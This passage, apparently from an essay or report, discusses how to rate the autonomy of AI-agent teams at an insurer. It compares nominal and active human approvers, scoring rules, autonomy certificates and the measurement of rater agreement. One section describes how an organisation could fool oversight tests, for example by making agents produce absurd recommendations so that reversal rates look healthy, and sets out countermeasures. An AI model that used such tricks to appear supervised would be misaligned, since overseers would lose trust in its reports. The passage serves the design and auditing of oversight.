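| Dimension | Score | A: peers | B: nominal approver | C: active reviewer |
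|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agents' share in the decision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deference | Share of planted errors the person accepts | None to measure | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Influence | 1 minus the people's influence | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Dependence | 1 minus the fall in success without the people | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Control of role changes | Agents' share in choosing who decides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

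Deference has no score in A because nobody there can accept or reject a decision. In B and C, the deference score includes errors the person may have been unable to recognise. The influence score for A comes from a different formula, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Control of role changes is 0 everywhere because the insurer decides who does what.

### Three ways to get a single result

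The three rules compared here are also constructions, although each uses a familiar idea.

If the rater takes a weighted average with equal weights, B scores (0 + 0.90 + 0.84 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.55 and C scores 0.32. A scores 0.51 if the rater leaves out the missing row and averages the other four.

A rater can consider only the agents' authority and take their highest score on any high-stakes goal, meaning any decision that could do serious damage. If payment is the only such decision, A scores 1, and B and C score 0.

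Under **conditional authority**, a person's formal authority counts only if they pass a test of whether they really review recommendations. Suppose passing requires catching more than half of the planted errors and reversing no more than 5% of correct recommendations. The reviewer in C passes, catching 80% of the errors and reversing 4% of correct recommendations. The approver in B fails, catching only 10% of the errors, so the rater treats the agents as having the authority. A and B score 1, and C scores 0.

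| Rule | A | B | C | Most to least autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.32 | B, A, C |
| Highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Conditional authority | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tied, then C |

A and B change places between the first two rules and tie under the third. Their order under the average also depends on the weights and on how the rater handles A's missing deference score. A moves ahead of B if authority gets 20% more weight than each of the other dimensions. A also moves ahead, with 0.61, if the rater enters 1 for the missing score, reasoning that no person corrects the agents' errors. If the rater enters 0 because nobody defers, A drops to 0.41.

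A rater who cared only about influence and dependence would rate C above A, at about 0.7 to 0.5. But no weights can put C above B, because B's agents score at least as high as C's on every dimension. Of the three comparisons, only this one doesn't depend on the rater's priorities.

Researchers who build economic and social indices have the same difficulty. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) compared ways of combining wellbeing scores for ten countries. One country with a high income and a near-zero environmental score came first under one method and last or nearly last under most methods that penalise a very low score. The countries with balanced scores moved by two places at most. B's profile is similarly uneven, with 0 for authority and high scores for deference, influence and dependence.

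As *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) explains, an average treats the dimensions as substitutes, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In B, the approver's formal authority offsets how little the approver uses it. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so penalises imbalance. It would be useless here because all three arrangements have at least one 0 and would score 0 overall.

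The weights can mislead too. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) advises against treating a dimension's official weight as its importance. In the average for B and C, control of role changes has a fifth of the weight but doesn't contribute to the difference between them, since both score 0.

Using the highest score is simpler, but the result depends heavily on which goals are listed as high-stakes. If the list also includes the price of a claim, and the approver can only approve or reject a payment, the agents in B and C have full authority over prices and all three arrangements score 1.

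If an insurer needs a single rating, I think conditional authority is the best of the three. It distinguishes B from C, which the highest score can't do, and it doesn't let one dimension offset another. It is also easy to explain, which *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) treats as an important property of any combined score. If a manager asks why B scores 1, the answer is that the approver missed 45 of 50 planted errors.

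The rule gives A and B the same score even though A would make a third fewer correct decisions without its people, so the profile should always accompany the score. The rule also shouldn't change the profile's authority row, which auditors still need.

The test has to take place under normal working conditions, because a reviewer who passes with 20 claims a day may fail with 200. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that oversight depends on whether the reviewer can keep up with the pace and volume of an agent's decisions.

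### Certifying a team whose people change

A rating has more practical effect if it determines what a team may do. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of technical specifications in a particular environment. A developer would apply in three steps:

1. The developer gives an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a private working copy of the agent.
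2. The developer also submits an autonomy case, which is an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
3. The outside body runs its own tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes.

The certificate would stay with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. If a new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, the developer has to renew it, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

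The specifications cover the model, its prompts and its tools, but not the people. If the insurer replaced the reviewer in C with the approver from B, it would have no technical change to report. The certificate would stay valid even though the share of planted errors caught would fall from 80% to 10%.

A certificate for a team should therefore also list each role and its rights, the test results of everyone whose authority counts, and the workload at which they took the test. It would need to be renewed when the agents changed, an approver left, the queue grew well beyond the tested workload, or the insurer changed the rules for handing over tasks.

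Testing each new approver on 50 planted errors takes ten working weeks if the approver handles 50 claims a day and 2% of them are planted errors. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but make it less realistic. Until the test ends, the insurer could have a second person check the new approver's decisions, or accept a rating that treats the agents as having the authority. In a large team, where someone is always new, it may be more practical to certify the insurer's testing procedure and let an outside body inspect samples of the results.

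A certificate should also be easy to lose. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that write software, an agent earns a level for one class of tasks by meeting set measures. It automatically drops to a lower level if later tests or its actual work show it has got worse, for instance after a model upgrade. The evidence for each level concerns the agent's work, even at the level where a person reviews whatever the system couldn't verify, so for B the insurer would need a similar rule for the person. If an approver's catch rate fell below the threshold, the team would lose its rating until the insurer shortened the queue, retrained the approver or added another check.

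*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, partly because people can't approve every action in long chains of work. This makes sense only if the evidence of reliability comes from something other than the approvals. Otherwise, agents with an inattentive approver like B's could be given more autonomy because nobody was checking their work.

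Passing the tests doesn't oblige an insurer to use the full level either. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an organisation should allow an agent only as much autonomy as the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. An insurer that wouldn't answer for 1,000 unreviewed payments should keep a reviewer like C's, however good the agents are.

### False precision

Critics can fairly object that 0.55 and 0.51 look like measurements but partly reflect arbitrary choices. Those choices are a bigger problem than sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the approver's catch rate would move B's average only between about 0.53 and 0.56, while the choice of how to fill in A's missing score changes A's average by 0.20.

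Some schemes add to the problem by rescaling. Hrabia and colleagues suggest setting the lowest value among the compared systems to 0 and the highest to 1. When a rater compares only two systems this way, the lower one on each capability gets 0 and the higher one gets 1, however small the difference.

The objection also applies to conditional authority, because it turns a gradual difference into a pass or a fail. To be reasonably sure that a person catches more than half of all errors, an insurer could require the whole 95% interval to lie above 50%. The person would then have to catch at least 32 of 50 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run would pass only about a third of the time with 50 planted errors, and just over half the time with 100.

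The best reply is that without a combined score, a manager who reads five separate results still has to weigh them to decide which team needs more checks, and nobody else can inspect that weighing. Publishing the weights at least lets others object to them. The rater can also report ranges and claim an order only where it holds under all reasonable weights. For the three arrangements, the rater would report that B's agents are more autonomous than C's overall and leave A's place open.

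### Staged reversals

Organisations have reasons to raise or lower a rating. Porter and colleagues note that a low autonomy level can make a risky system seem safe, while names like "Autopilot" make a car seem more capable than it is. An insurer that wanted B to look well supervised could tell its approver to reverse more claims.

If the approver reverses 12% at random, the influence score for the agents falls from 0.84 to 0.43, and B's average falls from 0.55 to 0.46, below A's. The lower average suggests that people have more control, even though the team has become less accurate. Conditional authority is not misleading here, because random reversals catch only about 12% of planted errors.

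Someone cheating more carefully would have the agents make some absurd recommendations, such as paying for a house the claimant never owned. If the agents did this in 100 of 1,000 claims, even an inattentive approver might reverse all 100. The logs would then contain about as many reversals as in C, and nearly all of them would be correct.

To prevent this, an outside tester should choose the planted errors, base them on real mistakes the agents have made, and ignore all other reversals. The tests should be spread over ordinary shifts so that the insurer can't bring in its best reviewer for them. Fixing the list of members and goals in advance prevents some easier tricks, such as moving the approver to another department on paper.

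People can still cheat, since they can learn to recognise even realistic errors. But testing is useful because it makes cheating harder. Anyone can raise a reversal rate by pressing a button, whereas the easiest way to catch varied, realistic errors week after week may be to read the claims.

### When raters disagree

Two competent raters may also give the same team different scores. Cihon and colleagues had three people rate their ten applications and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce:

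kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The overall result was 0.64, which the paper describes as substantial. The result was 0.65 for whether the agents consult a person, but only 0.30 for the actions the agents can take.

The gap in kappa probably exaggerates the difference in agreement. The final ratings for actions put eight applications in the higher group and two in the middle one. If the individual ratings had the same spread, two raters would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 84% for consulting a person. Anyone rating mixed teams should therefore report percent agreement alongside kappa, especially if most teams get the same score.

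Clearer instructions probably help. In the first round of Porter and colleagues' evaluation, four of seven people found the process easy, quite easy or only "some effort". After the researchers clarified the descriptions of the levels, all nine people in the second round did. The two rounds involved different people, though, and people who find a scheme easy to use may still give the same system different scores.

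Raters can settle disagreements about facts more easily than disagreements about definitions. If two raters disagree about whether the approver in B can change a price, they can check the rules or ask the approver to try. More evidence about the team will not settle whether the inspector's report is an intervention, so the raters need to define "intervention" in the method before they score anything.

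When neither works, Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels, so as not to underestimate the risk. This is sensible for a safety review, but doing it on every dimension could make an ordinary team look alarming. A profile would be more informative if it gave both scores and each rater's reasons. An insurer that sees 0 and 0.98 for the decision-making of the agents in B can then tell that one rater counted required approvals and the other counted reversals.
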